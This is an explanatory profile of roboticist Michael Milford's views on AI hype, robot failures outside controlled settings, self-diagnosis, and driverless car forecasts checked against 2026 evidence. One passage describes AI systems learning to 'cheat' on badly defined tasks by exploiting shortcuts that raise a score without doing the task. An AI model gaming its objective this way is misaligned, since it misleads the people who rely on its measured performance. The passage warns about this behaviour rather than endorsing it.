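# Michael Milford on AI hype and the limits and risks of AI and robotics

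## Who Michael Milford is and what he says AI can do

Michael Milford is a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia, and joint director of its Centre for Robotics. He studies how robots and vehicles work out where they are. He also spends a lot of time explaining artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics to people outside the field, including schoolchildren, property developers and soldiers. Much of what he tells them is about hype, meaning claims about a technology's ability, timing or value that go beyond the evidence.

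AI is software that does things people normally need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or answering a question. Most AI today consists of neural networks, which are large sets of simple, connected calculations. A computer adjusts their settings by working through many examples, called training data. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Some robots use a lot of AI and some hardly any, so progress in one field is a weak guide to progress in the other.

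### Research and funding

Milford began his doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2003 and, with his supervisor Gordon Wyeth, set out to improve robot navigation by modelling the brains of rats. Neuroscientists had known since the early 1970s that rodents have place cells, neurons that fire only when the animal is at a specific place. RatSLAM, which Milford, Wyeth and a colleague published in 2004, used a model of the hippocampus, the part of the brain where those cells are found. A robot using it could build a map and track its position on that map at the same time. In 2008 Milford and Wyeth mapped a suburb with one camera and no lasers. QUT counts both papers among his key publications. In *Michael Milford*, an undated interview for the transport research centre iMOVE, he said that parts of this work took about a decade to get from neuroscience to trials at mine sites.

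Much of his later research is on visual place recognition. A robot converts each camera image into a long list of numbers and stores it. When a new image comes in, the robot converts that too and looks for the closest match. Matching is hard when the same street looks different at night or in snow. SeqSLAM (Milford and Wyeth, 2012) handles this by comparing sequences of images. A single image from a rainy midnight may match nothing from a summer afternoon, but a whole sequence in the right order still matches. Matching is also hard when two places look alike. *Going Places* (Milford and Fischer, 2025) describes a robot that mistakes a corridor in one building for a similar corridor in another. The mapping software may then force the two corridors into the same position and warp the entire map.

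Since 2022 he has led a team working on positioning without satellites, under a government fellowship worth about A$2.7 million. The Australian Research Council's *2021 Laureate Profile* cites Australia's reliance on other countries' GPS satellites as the motive. The project page, QUT's *Re-Evolving Nature’s Best Positioning Systems for People and Their Machines*, lists the defence forces first among the intended users. It also records a further A$483,934 in March 2025 to commercialise the technology.

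Milford teaches the public partly through his company, Math Thrills, which publishes educational books, including children's guides to AI and to autonomous vehicles (vehicles that drive themselves in some or all conditions). He told QUT (2021) that he wanted future generations to know the "pros and cons". He also makes *Hacking Academia*, a video and podcast series on academic careers, and won a national prize for mentoring researchers, as QUT (2025) reported.

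Milford is not a neutral observer. His team has worked with Ford and Caterpillar on patented vehicle navigation, and Amazon, Intel and Google DeepMind have funded or collaborated with it, according to his biography in the Australian Shareholders' Association's *Queensland Investor Summit 2026*. In his university profile, QUT's *Professor Michael Milford*, he also names NVIDIA and the US Air Force's research office, and says the projects he has led or co-led total more than A$48 million. The profile lists only the projects with Australian competitive grants, because confidentiality agreements cover the rest, so outsiders can't work out how much of the money comes from companies whose technologies he assesses in public.

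His military ties are easier to see because he showed them on slides to an army audience. One project, part of the arms maker Rheinmetall's Autonomous Combat Warrior programme, involves software that tells mud, water, rocks and vegetation apart so that an unmanned ground vehicle can choose where to drive. Another, with six universities, had up to $15 million in funding from Australia's defence science agency and the US Office of Naval Research.

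All this would probably push him towards saying that a problem is hard and needs more work, rather than towards overselling finished products, because a researcher's funding depends on a problem being important and still unsolved. Claims of that kind therefore need the most scrutiny. In April 2021, for instance, he told QUT (2021) that detailed maps for autonomous vehicles were a chance for Australia to lead, provided that government and industry worked together. He had run research projects on such maps. He may well have been right, but his statement should get less credit than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain.

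### Where his views are on record

The earliest substantial source is a written debate between Milford and Peter Stratton, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Queensland, about jobs, driverless cars and whether machines might take over. The Queensland Brain Institute's *What is the future of AI?* reprints it from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The University of Queensland's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2017) lists the debate under 18 July 2017.

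The fullest source is Milford's set of army slides, *Robotics, AI and Autonomy*, subtitled "Moving Beyond The Hype to a Deeper Understanding". The slides are undated but can safely be dated to June 2021. They carry the title of a conference, Future Technologies of War, which The Cove (2021), the Australian Army's professional education site, held in Brisbane on 23 June 2021, and another speaker's slides, Devitt's *Ethics Uplift* (2021), bear that date. Milford's slides are limited as evidence because they give conclusions without the talk that went with them. For example, one heading is "An AI Fable", but the slides don't include the fable.

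In July 2026 Milford told a property magazine that AI both excited and "absolutely terrified" him, and that ChatGPT was the most significant shift of the past five years (Della Bosca, 2026, *Excited, Terrified*). He also gave a TEDxQUT talk that year, *What Experts Aren't Telling You About AI*. The summary in QUT's speaker profile, *Professor Michael Milford*, describes the talk as "a balanced, optimistic guide" to uncertainty and constant change, but doesn't mention anything specific that AI can or cannot do.

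### A rule of thumb for what AI can do

Milford's most testable statement appears on an army slide. He proposes that, with enough attention and resources, developers can build AI that matches or surpasses people on "most constrained tasks". A constrained task has a limited range of inputs and a clear standard of success. His two conditions are that developers can get enough representative training data and can define ideal performance.

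Milford treats people as the main resource, calling talent "arguably the single most important element". He says the spread of ready-made AI packages has fostered a "partial illusion" of democratisation, because anyone can run the tools but mastery often takes scarce experts, proprietary data and enormous computing power. Experts were expensive, but hardware for a small project was cheap even then (he prices a graphics card at about A$1,100).

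Speech recognition is a good example of a constrained task because it turns sound into words that a listener can check. Driving is harder to classify. Milford called it "a somewhat constrained problem" in the iMOVE interview, narrower than general intelligence but complex enough to force advances in AI.

In the data condition, "representative" matters more than quantity. Milford told QUT that European mapping systems fail to recognise features unique to Australia. More European footage would not fix that. QUT (2019) had earlier described a more direct remedy, his team's plan to drive a sensor-laden electric Renault 1,200 kilometres to find out how AI coped with Australian roads. In the army slides, Milford makes the same point under the heading "Only as good as what you feed it", with a link to a 2015 post by Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer who found that Google's photo service had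 labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas.

Ideal performance is easy to define in the board game Go, where a program wins or loses. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the world champion by the time of the 2017 debate. Ideal performance is surprisingly hard to define in Milford's own specialty, place recognition. Some researchers count a match as correct if the stored image was taken within a set distance of the robot's position, such as 25 metres, though Milford and Fischer concede that the threshold is often arbitrary. Others want the two images to show much the same scene. A robot that returns to the same spot facing the other way can pass the first test and fail the second. Milford and Fischer think recognising a place is almost always a means to something else, so the best system is the one that best serves the robot's job. That is sensible, but someone still has to define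 success at the job.

A badly defined problem leads to what Milford describes as AI systems learning to "cheat" outrageously, though no intent is involved. Training rewards whatever raises the score, and the easiest way to raise the score on such a problem may have little to do with the task. For example, if a team films one street only at dusk and every other street at noon, a network can "recognise" that street by its orange light, score perfectly in testing, and then fail to recognise the street the next morning.

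Milford pairs this warning with the opposite point, that AI can extract far more from data than a person could conceive of. The two cases can look identical from the outside because both produce a surprisingly high score. One check he lists on his slides is to manipulate the input and see how the output changes. He also reproduces images from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which changes too slight for people to notice made a network misidentify pictures. On another slide he says that people can audit small networks directly, and part of his fellowship proposes very compact positioning networks that engineers can inspect. This approach is plausible for a positioning system but does not carry over easily to the largest language models, which owe much of their ability to their size.

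### How the rule holds up in 2026

Machine-checked mathematics is close to an ideal case for the rule. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so the definition of success is exact and a computer can apply it easily. AI systems now produce research-level proofs that pass such checks. The rule may even be too strict here. No one has training examples of the proof of an unsolved problem, but a system can make many attempts and learn from the ones the checker accepts, so a precise enough definition of success can partly replace representative data. The cheating problem is smaller but remains, because the checker verifies only the statement that someone typed in. If that statement is easier than the one intended, even a correct proof of it leaves the original problem unsolved.

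It is hard to say that general-purpose language models perform a constrained task. In his slides, Milford's example of a language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its successors write software, translate, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, and no one built a separate system for each.

The rule can be defended in two ways. First, Milford gives conditions under which AI will probably succeed and nowhere says that AI must fail outside them, so a success on a loosely defined task does not refute him. But this defence makes the rule less useful to the army officer or property developer who wants to know what AI *cannot* do. Second, a language model's basic training task, predicting the next word of a text, is tightly constrained. The data are abundant, and the text itself always supplies the right answer. On this reading, the rule held for the task that developers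 set, but it did not predict how many other abilities models would gain from learning it.

The second reading also explains where these models remain less reliable. "Predict the next word" has an ideal answer but "give good advice" does not, so developers must train towards a stand-in, such as human judges' ratings, and the problem is badly posed again. The rule therefore still seems useful for predicting where AI will be reliable, but rather poor at predicting how far its abilities will spread. Neither the July 2026 interview nor the summary of the TEDx talk returns to the rule. Milford does say in the interview that people are "only just starting to scratch the surface" of what ChatGPT means, which suggests that he would not now set AI's limits where a strict reading of the 2021 slide might put them.

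### Absolutes and experts

Milford had told his army audience not to treat any such boundary as fixed. In his closing recommendations, he warned against "unchanging absolutes", such as the claims that AI will "never be like a human" or that it "solves everything". He wants people to see through hype without dismissing everything, and to keep an up-to-date sense of the range of possible outcomes.

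This advice is hard to criticize and easy to follow because it rules out only the extremes. The most substantive part is about updating one's views, and events have supported it. In the 2017 debate, Milford expected the major advances to come from large neural networks with more data and, probably, from biology, his own research area. Language models owe far more to the first. In March 2025, he told a public forum that people had ridiculed robots as "glorified puppets" only four years earlier, and that ChatGPT had reversed this by letting the same robots appear to hold a conversation (QUT, 2025). Someone with a fixed view of AI in 2021, whether optimistic or skeptical, would have had to give up much of it.

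Milford does not always follow this advice himself, at least in his grant-writing. The description of his fellowship states that current positioning technologies "do not and will never meet" the required targets. Funders reward such absolute claims, which is one more reason to prefer what he tells audiences who are not paying for the research.

Milford also warns about whom to believe. Under the heading "Beware Technical Lightweights", he argues that the key technology is so recent that often only junior people know it well. He says senior figures such as professors, futurists and top executives lack deep understanding if they have not kept retraining, and that those who do not know their own limits "can be extremely dangerous". Milford is a professor, so this test applies to him too. He passes it easily on robot navigation, where he had a long review of the field in press at the end of 2025.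 On language models, the economy and the risk of catastrophe, he speaks as a well-informed researcher from a neighbouring field, and his publications give much less support to what he says. Lay audiences cannot see whether a senior expert has kept retraining, so the best substitute is probably to ask what the expert has built or measured lately and how closely that relates to the claim.

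## Why robots struggle outside controlled settings

Milford's account of where robots fail draws on his own specialty, so it deserves more weight than most of his public claims. He told his army audience that automation was spreading through ports, mines and warehouses "relatively quietly in the background". Operators can map these sites, fence them off and keep most people out. Streets, homes and building sites are unstructured environments, meaning nobody has arranged them for robots, and the people and objects in them change unpredictably. Milford gives four main reasons why robots do worse there.

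### Four obstacles

Robots struggle outside controlled settings partly because of corner cases, which are rare situations that nobody designed or trained the system for, such as a person carrying a large mirror across a road. Each kind is rare, but there are so many that a robot working all day will keep running into them, and its training data will hold few examples of each. In the iMOVE interview, Milford doubted that engineers could refine existing methods to 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, and said that some researchers were turning to biology for ideas. Milford works on biologically inspired robotics himself, so his suggestion that biology might help deserves less trust than his doubt about existing methods.

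People are a harder problem because a robot has to predict what they will do as well as recognise them. Even when a car's camera correctly identifies a pedestrian at the kerb, the car still has to predict whether that person is about to step out. Milford calls pedestrians and other vulnerable road users "arguably the most difficult challenge" for autonomous vehicles. A sharper camera would help only a little, because it would not show what the pedestrian will do next.

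Every sensor also fails in some conditions. Satellite positioning drops out in tunnels and between tall buildings. Radar works through fog and smoke but doesn't capture fine detail. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, maps the surroundings accurately except in heavy rain or dust. Cameras are cheap and supply the most information, but they are poor at measuring distance and work poorly in darkness and bad weather. Engineers combine sensors because they tend to fail at different times, though the robot then has to determine which one is reliable.

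The last obstacle is hardware. Under the heading "Hardware is HARD", Milford argues that progress is usually slow where physics limits it, as in energy storage, hands and walking. A company can copy better software to a million robots overnight, but a better battery may need new chemistry and a new factory. One Boston Dynamics robot on his slides ran for half an hour and probably cost six figures.

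### The value of detecting failure

Since no robot will avoid every failure, Milford puts a lot of weight on self-diagnosis, a system's ability to detect that its own output is not fit to use. He compares two positioning systems. System 1 is right 99.9% of the time and never detects its errors. System 2 is right only 99% of the time but detects 99% of its errors. Over a million position estimates, they perform as follows:

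| Outcome | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 999,000 | 990,000 |
| Wrong, and the system flags it | 0 | 9,900 |
| Wrong, and nothing flags it | 1,000 | 100 |

System 2 makes ten times as many errors as System 1, but the robot acts on only a tenth as many. However, it must stop or get help 9,900 times, which is 11 interruptions for each hidden error avoided. System 2 is therefore better only if a hidden error does more than 11 times the harm of an interruption. That is clearly the case for a heavy truck near people, but System 1 may well be the better choice for a vacuum cleaner.

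Milford's example leaves out false alarms. If System 2 also flagged 1% of its correct estimates, it would add another 9,900 interruptions, doubling the number of interruptions per hidden error avoided to 22. Flagging every estimate would remove all hidden errors, but the robot would never move. Milford makes a similar point about cars, saying that engineers can already build an "entirely safe" autonomous vehicle that is "entirely unusable". The hard part is detecting real failures without stopping for false alarms, and he concedes that System 2 is hard to create.

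Poor self-diagnosis also limits what Milford calls technology crutches, outside aids that make up for what a machine cannot do. His main example is a remote human operator who takes over when an autonomous vehicle gets into trouble. He says this works only in some applications and depends critically on the vehicle's ability to analyse itself. In the example above, the operator would hear about the 9,900 flagged errors but not the other 100. False alarms would also require the company to employ more operators, which could make a technically sound crutch too expensive.

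### A coin and a building site

In an undated interview with Pedestrian.TV, an Australian youth news site, Milford said that no robot could "come remotely close" to reaching into its pocket and feeling around for a 20-cent coin. People do this without thinking, but the hand has to search by touch, tell the coin from a key or a fold of cloth, and grip a thin disc against fabric that gives way. Many things that people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

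Milford took a similar lesson from his first tour of a commercial building site. He told Della Bosca in July 2026 that he was impressed by the skill needed to manage such a "complex and dynamic endeavour", and that the tour gave him a visceral understanding of why innovation there is so difficult. Technologists are tempted to think robots can easily help, he said, and "then reality hits". He expects only limited returns from adding the technology to existing workflows, and thinks real integration will need substantial and perhaps uncomfortable changes in how the industry works.

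That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the main commercial argument for humanoid robots, machines with a roughly human body. Their makers hope a humanoid can take over a person's job without anyone rearranging the workplace.

### Milford on humanoids

Milford has said little about humanoid robots. QUT (2025) reported that, at a public forum in March 2025, he hoped for a future in which they would work alongside people without replacing them. Sue Keay, the founder of the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, also spoke at the forum and disagreed about the robots' form. She envisioned "purely functional" robots, and thought that machines able to put the washing on or pick up Lego were still a long way off.

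At the forum, Milford said that chatbots had quickly changed how the public saw robots, but not that they had made robots more capable. A machine that talks fluently may still be unable to pick up a cup, and audiences easily miss the difference. He does not appear to have published anything fuller on humanoids or on general-purpose robots, which are robots of any shape intended for many different tasks. His centre has a humanoid called QUTie for studying how people react to such machines, but in QUT (2026) his colleague Jonathan Roberts speaks for that project. There is therefore no good basis for citing Milford as either a believer or a sceptic on when humanoids will become useful.

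### Brooks's argument about touch

Milford says that hardware improves slowly, while Rodney Brooks argues, in much more detail, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors.

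Brooks points out that in machine learning's big successes with speech, images and text, engineers first processed the raw signals with methods that drew on a long history of recording and transmitting sounds, pictures and words. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Figure and Tesla, two leading humanoid companies, were training their robots mainly on video of people doing chores, which contains no touch data. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

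His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The films show how much people rely on touch, but they are weaker evidence that a robot needs it, because she still lit the match using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. A robot that took four times as long as a person would still be useful for many chores.

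The best reply comes from Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company trains a single large model on data from many robot tasks and then adapts it to new ones. It attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. It argues that a model cannot learn to scrub a pan from the web, because people have never written down how to do it, but can learn from enough examples of robots acting. To test this, the company used household challenges by Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks. For most tasks, staff collected under nine hours of new data. The robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan, with an average success rate of 52%. A comparison model without the earlier robot training failed at every task.

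Holson had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more, but the company completed 11 of the 15 within months, he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots had no force sensors, which Holson had thought they would need to insert a key and spread peanut butter. A camera on the robot's wrist shows how the rubber fingers and the object deform, and the model infers the forces from that. Holson has since cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

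These results count against the strong claim that robots cannot learn delicate work without touch data, but they don't settle the matter, because the camera could see at least some of what the fingers were doing in every task. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), an interview with two makers of robot hands and sensors, points out that a closed hand can hide important points of contact. Speed is another difficulty. *In good hands* gives the example of stopping a knife just before it cuts into a table, which requires a response within milliseconds.

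Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, researchers at Physical Intelligence, also dispute the kind of point Milford makes about hardware. They believe that a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robotics back, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Their company's own test only partly supports this view, since the robot failed two of the hardest challenges because of its body. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. The gripper's width is hardly a limit set by physics, though, as making it narrower is an ordinary design change.

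### Success rates in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, is the broadest survey of what robots can do. Rivière and Denain looked for evidence of reliability, speed and what they call transfer, meaning success with objects and places not in the training data. The figures below come from their survey. Several were originally company claims, and the warehouse figure is based on interviews with roboticists.

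| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking and unloading | Over 99% | Sites that operators can design around the robot |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | Uniform items, one 24-hour run |
| Sorting packages | About 95% | One-hour demonstration, a quarter of human speed |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Simple garments |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower than a person |

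Success rates fall as the objects become more varied, as one would expect from Milford's account. Even the best rates are far below the 99.999% he mentioned, but many jobs don't need that reliability because mistakes such as a badly folded napkin harm nobody. The more serious problem is that developers rarely measure how well their robots' skills transfer to new conditions. Physical Intelligence is a partial exception. Its robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms they had not trained in, though they often failed at the first attempt. Holson warned that the company's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times more data.

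Construction fits Milford's account too. Rivière and Denain found that construction robots are mostly specialised machines that handle single steps, such as bricklaying or surveying, on sites that keep changing.

Rivière and Denain point out that robots already inspect pipelines underwater and haul ore in remote mines, and that a helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, though nobody arranged the seabed or Mars for robots. They explain that navigation leaves room for error, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. So an unstructured environment is only part of the difficulty, and the size of the error that a task can tolerate matters at least as much.

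Of Milford's three hardware examples, walking has advanced fastest. In August 2026 two humanoids ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Hands lag well behind. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that robots at the same games struggled to hammer nails. Energy storage still limits most designs. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours per charge, according to Rivière and Denain.

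Robot prices have dropped more than Milford's heading might suggest, and one small humanoid sells for $13,500. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks doubts that prices can keep falling for long. Engineers could cut the current in a computer circuit about four-million-fold without stopping it from working, but a robot has to lift real loads, so he thinks its parts could shrink perhaps fourfold.

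Legs also weaken the case for System 2, which depends on a robot being able to stop safely when it detects a fault. A wheeled robot usually can, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. Holson says that even staying balanced can take fast, forceful movements that are dangerous to anyone nearby. He prefers arms on a wheeled base for that reason.

### Remote operators in the home

Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X, relies on the sort of crutch that Milford described. When 1X launched it in October 2025, every chore needed a remote operator, according to DroneXL (2025), which drew on a Wall Street Journal reporter's test. Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that by February 2026 it still needed help and ran for four hours on a charge. For difficult tasks, an employee in a virtual reality headset takes control and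 can see inside the customer's house, while the system records the session for training. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, considers the loss of privacy an inherent risk.

1X says newer software lets Neo act by itself across "countless scenarios". The company does not appear to have published how often an operator steps in, and without that number outsiders can't tell how much of the work the robot does on its own.

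Neo also shows a way around part of Milford's objection. Notebookcheck explains that customers can schedule remote help for tasks the robot cannot yet handle. A person decides in advance that the job is too hard, so the robot doesn't have to recognize that itself. This wouldn't help if Neo dropped a glass halfway through a job it was supposed to manage. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm in Rivière and Denain's survey, comes closer to what Milford had in mind. It calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item, and it works in an area without people, where a pause does little harm.

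### The coin task today

Robots can now do parts of the coin task, so Milford's "remotely close" is out of date. *TACTFUL* (2026) describes a multi-fingered robot hand that explores a confined space by touch, locates the objects in it and identifies them from a known set. *GLoTouch* (2026) describes a simpler two-fingered gripper that searches a container, compares what it feels with a digital model of the target and grasps the match, all without an external camera.

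Robots still seem unable to do the full task. Both systems need to know the objects' shapes beforehand, and a pocket shifts around the hand, unlike a container, which holds its shape. When Scientific American asked how robots might find keys in a pocket without a human sense of touch, Holson replied that nobody knows yet. Rich Walker, whose company Shadow Robot makes some of the most advanced robot hands, used the same example in the ARIA interview in July 2026 to explain why touch remains difficult. He proposed a more modest test of meaningful progress, which was to reliably unscrew the lids of many different bottles.

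## How to judge a forecast: the case of driverless cars

Many business audiences know the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner made popular. On this curve, expectations of a new technology rise steeply to a peak, collapse into a trough when early products disappoint, and then climb gently to a plateau of everyday use. Milford objects that the curve "implicitly assumes eventual success", as he puts it in the heading of the army slide that shows it.

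Anyone who places driverless cars in the trough has therefore already forecast that they will recover, without examining the cars themselves. Some technologies never recover, and while in the trough they look much like the ones that do. AI's own history can make the curve seem more reliable than it is, because the field recovered from several "winters" in which it lost funding and talent. Milford attributes that recovery to far more computing power and far more data. Neither was bound to happen just because the field was in a slump.

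### Thresholds instead of a cycle

Instead of the cycle, Milford draws performance rising over time and crossing a series of viability thresholds, the levels at which a given use starts to pay for itself. His typical example is voice recognition, which crossed two thresholds, both well short of perfection. It first became worth selling on smartphones when the phone still had to send the audio to a remote computer, and it crossed the second threshold when the phone could do the job offline.

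For autonomous vehicles in general, Milford puts ports and logistics at the first threshold, mines at the second and, with a question mark, slow delivery vehicles at the third. He charts widespread robotaxis (driverless taxis for the public) separately because their first threshold is close to perfection. A port vehicle can earn money while it is still quite limited, which helps pay for the next improvement. A robotaxi company earns little until it has solved most of the problem, so investors have to fund nearly all of the development. Milford says experts disagree about how to close the remaining gap and are unsure how to measure it.

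The safety of driverless cars was hard to measure because serious crashes are rare. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that human drivers on the kinds of streets it serves have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. One of Waymo's early safety studies covered 7.1 million miles. At the human rate, a fleet would have about 1.5 such crashes on average over that distance, and a better than one-in-five chance of having none. A record of no serious crashes over several million miles is therefore weak evidence that a driverless car is safer than a human driver.

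Milford's chart is more useful than the hype cycle because it makes people specify which use they are forecasting. But it has no numbers and shows each threshold as a fixed line. A company can lower the threshold by choosing easier streets, mapping them first and paying remote staff to help the cars, which is roughly what Waymo did.

### Milford's own forecasts

In the 2017 debate that the Queensland Brain Institute reprints, Stratton and Milford discussed what AI would bring over the next ten years. Stratton thought cars were still a long way from driving without a licensed driver ready to take over instantly, because bad weather, roadworks and accidents call for judgement and common sense. Milford disagreed. He saw "no real reason" why fully autonomous ride-sharing fleets would not operate in affluent city centres, and cited nuTonomy, a start-up pursuing that strategy in Singapore and Boston.

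By 2021 Milford was telling the army that driverless cars would probably need significant advances in AI. He also suggested that the cars' biggest impact might come from those advances, which would affect everything else. So far that suggestion looks wrong, since the AI that has spread most widely came from language models.

He was even more cautious when he spoke to the Australian broadcaster SBS around January 2023. Ford and Volkswagen had just shut their driverless-car company Argo AI, and Motional, which had grown partly out of nuTonomy, was laying off staff. Milford called it "a moment of reckoning". He said the technical problems had turned out much harder than everyone hoped, and people who in 2017 had talked of a $7 trillion market were wondering whether it was viable. Yet he said the technology was "definitely not dead", and he thought nobody could say for certain whether driverless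 cars would become widespread.

In a 2024 interview with Drive, an Australian motoring site, Milford said fully autonomous passenger cars were at least five or ten years away, if they came at all. He called economics arguably the biggest obstacle.

Milford probably did become somewhat less optimistic, but his forecasts could all be right because the 2017 one was about fleets in rich city centres and the later ones were about driverless cars becoming common. The 2023 statement is the hardest to score because it rules nothing out. If Milford had given, for example, a one-in-three chance of widespread driverless cars by 2035, readers would have learned more and could eventually have checked it.

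### Driverless taxis in mapped cities

The 2017 forecast came true within its ten years. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using the state regulator's data, that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week.

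Stratton was wrong about these cities, because nobody sits in the cars ready to take the wheel. He was partly right that the cars would need human judgement. Between July and September, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. By the end of July, the company had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Stratton also listed snow as a difficulty, and Denver's winter will test how well the cars handle it.

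The best outside evidence on safety is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. Companies must report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often leave unreported. According to *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the result, the researchers made the two sets of records comparable by reading each incident report and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

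That judgement is subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss well over 100 crashes to erase the difference between driverless cars and human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports a total of 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers at the comparison rate would have had about 200. The results varied a lot by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

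Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first two rows are calculated from the company's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
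| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, arguably the hardest challenge in Milford's view, show some of the largest reductions. Rear-end crashes show the smallest. Many of those are probably people driving into the back of a Waymo, since *Rise of the machines* found that the driverless vehicle was seldom the one that hit the other.

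Waymo chose the method, but it publishes a list of the crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis. The human figures leave out freeways. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are so rare that even this mileage allows only a weak comparison of death rates. Within those limits, the gap that Milford said was so hard to measure can now be measured for injuries, and Waymo appears to have closed it in these cities.

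However, the threshold on his chart is financial, and it is much less clear that Waymo has crossed it. Alphabet does not appear to publish Waymo's profit or loss separately. The nearest figure is a year old and covers a group of experimental businesses that includes Waymo. The group lost $1.43 billion on revenue of $344 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*.

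In California, 47.9% of the miles driven between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The cars therefore drove about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. Remote help rose in line with miles rather than rides, so empty driving uses staff time as well as electricity. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, which would be bad for profits, or that cars were preparing for new areas, which might be a temporary cost of growth. Milford's view that economics is the biggest obstacle is still credible, even where the cars drive well.

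### Any road, in any weather

No company appears to sell a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. Waymo still has people drive its cars around a city to map it before it offers rides there (Vimal, 2026, *Waymo to enter EU market with Munich robotaxi plans*). Tesla owners can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a much wider range of roads, but the driver has to watch it constantly. Haghani, in *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*, argues that this blurs the line between human and machine control.

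A road test in Milford's home state shows that the Tesla system is far from working alone. Zuduo Zheng, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used one Tesla Model Y with the system every day for more than 100 days. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation in how it interpreted the road. The team never completed a trip without intervening.

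The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. In places with time-restricted speed limits, such as school zones, the team had to step in more than 90% of the time. Zheng once braked hard near a railway crossing because the car might otherwise have stopped on the tracks. He also says it often drove with a precision people would find hard to match.

Most of the events were everyday situations, which counts somewhat against the common view, shared by Milford, that corner cases are a central difficulty. The results fit his point about representative data better, because school zones and Australia's merging rules are local, and a system can drive well elsewhere without handling them.

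The test cannot show whether the car was more dangerous than a human driver. Zheng doesn't report how far the car drove or compare it with human drivers, and his count of events mixes close calls with misreadings. Researchers looking for faults may also intervene sooner than commuters would. Tesla's reply is no better as evidence. The company told a parliamentary inquiry that cars had driven more than 160 million kilometres in Australia and New Zealand with the system on, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). That figure shows that people use the system, but without a crash rate it cannot show whether the system is safe.

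If Milford's 2024 forecast meant driverless cars that can go anywhere, it has held up so far. The earliest date he gave was 2029, and the Queensland results give little reason to expect such cars much sooner.

### Driverless cars in Australia

Australians cannot yet hail or buy a driverless car. Current laws do not allow automated vehicles in general use on public roads, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles*. At the time of the SBS interview, a national safety law was due in 2026. The National Transport Commission says transport ministers agreed in November 2025 to instead allow conditional deployment in selected locations from 2027. Tesla now expects the national safety law to take effect in 2029.

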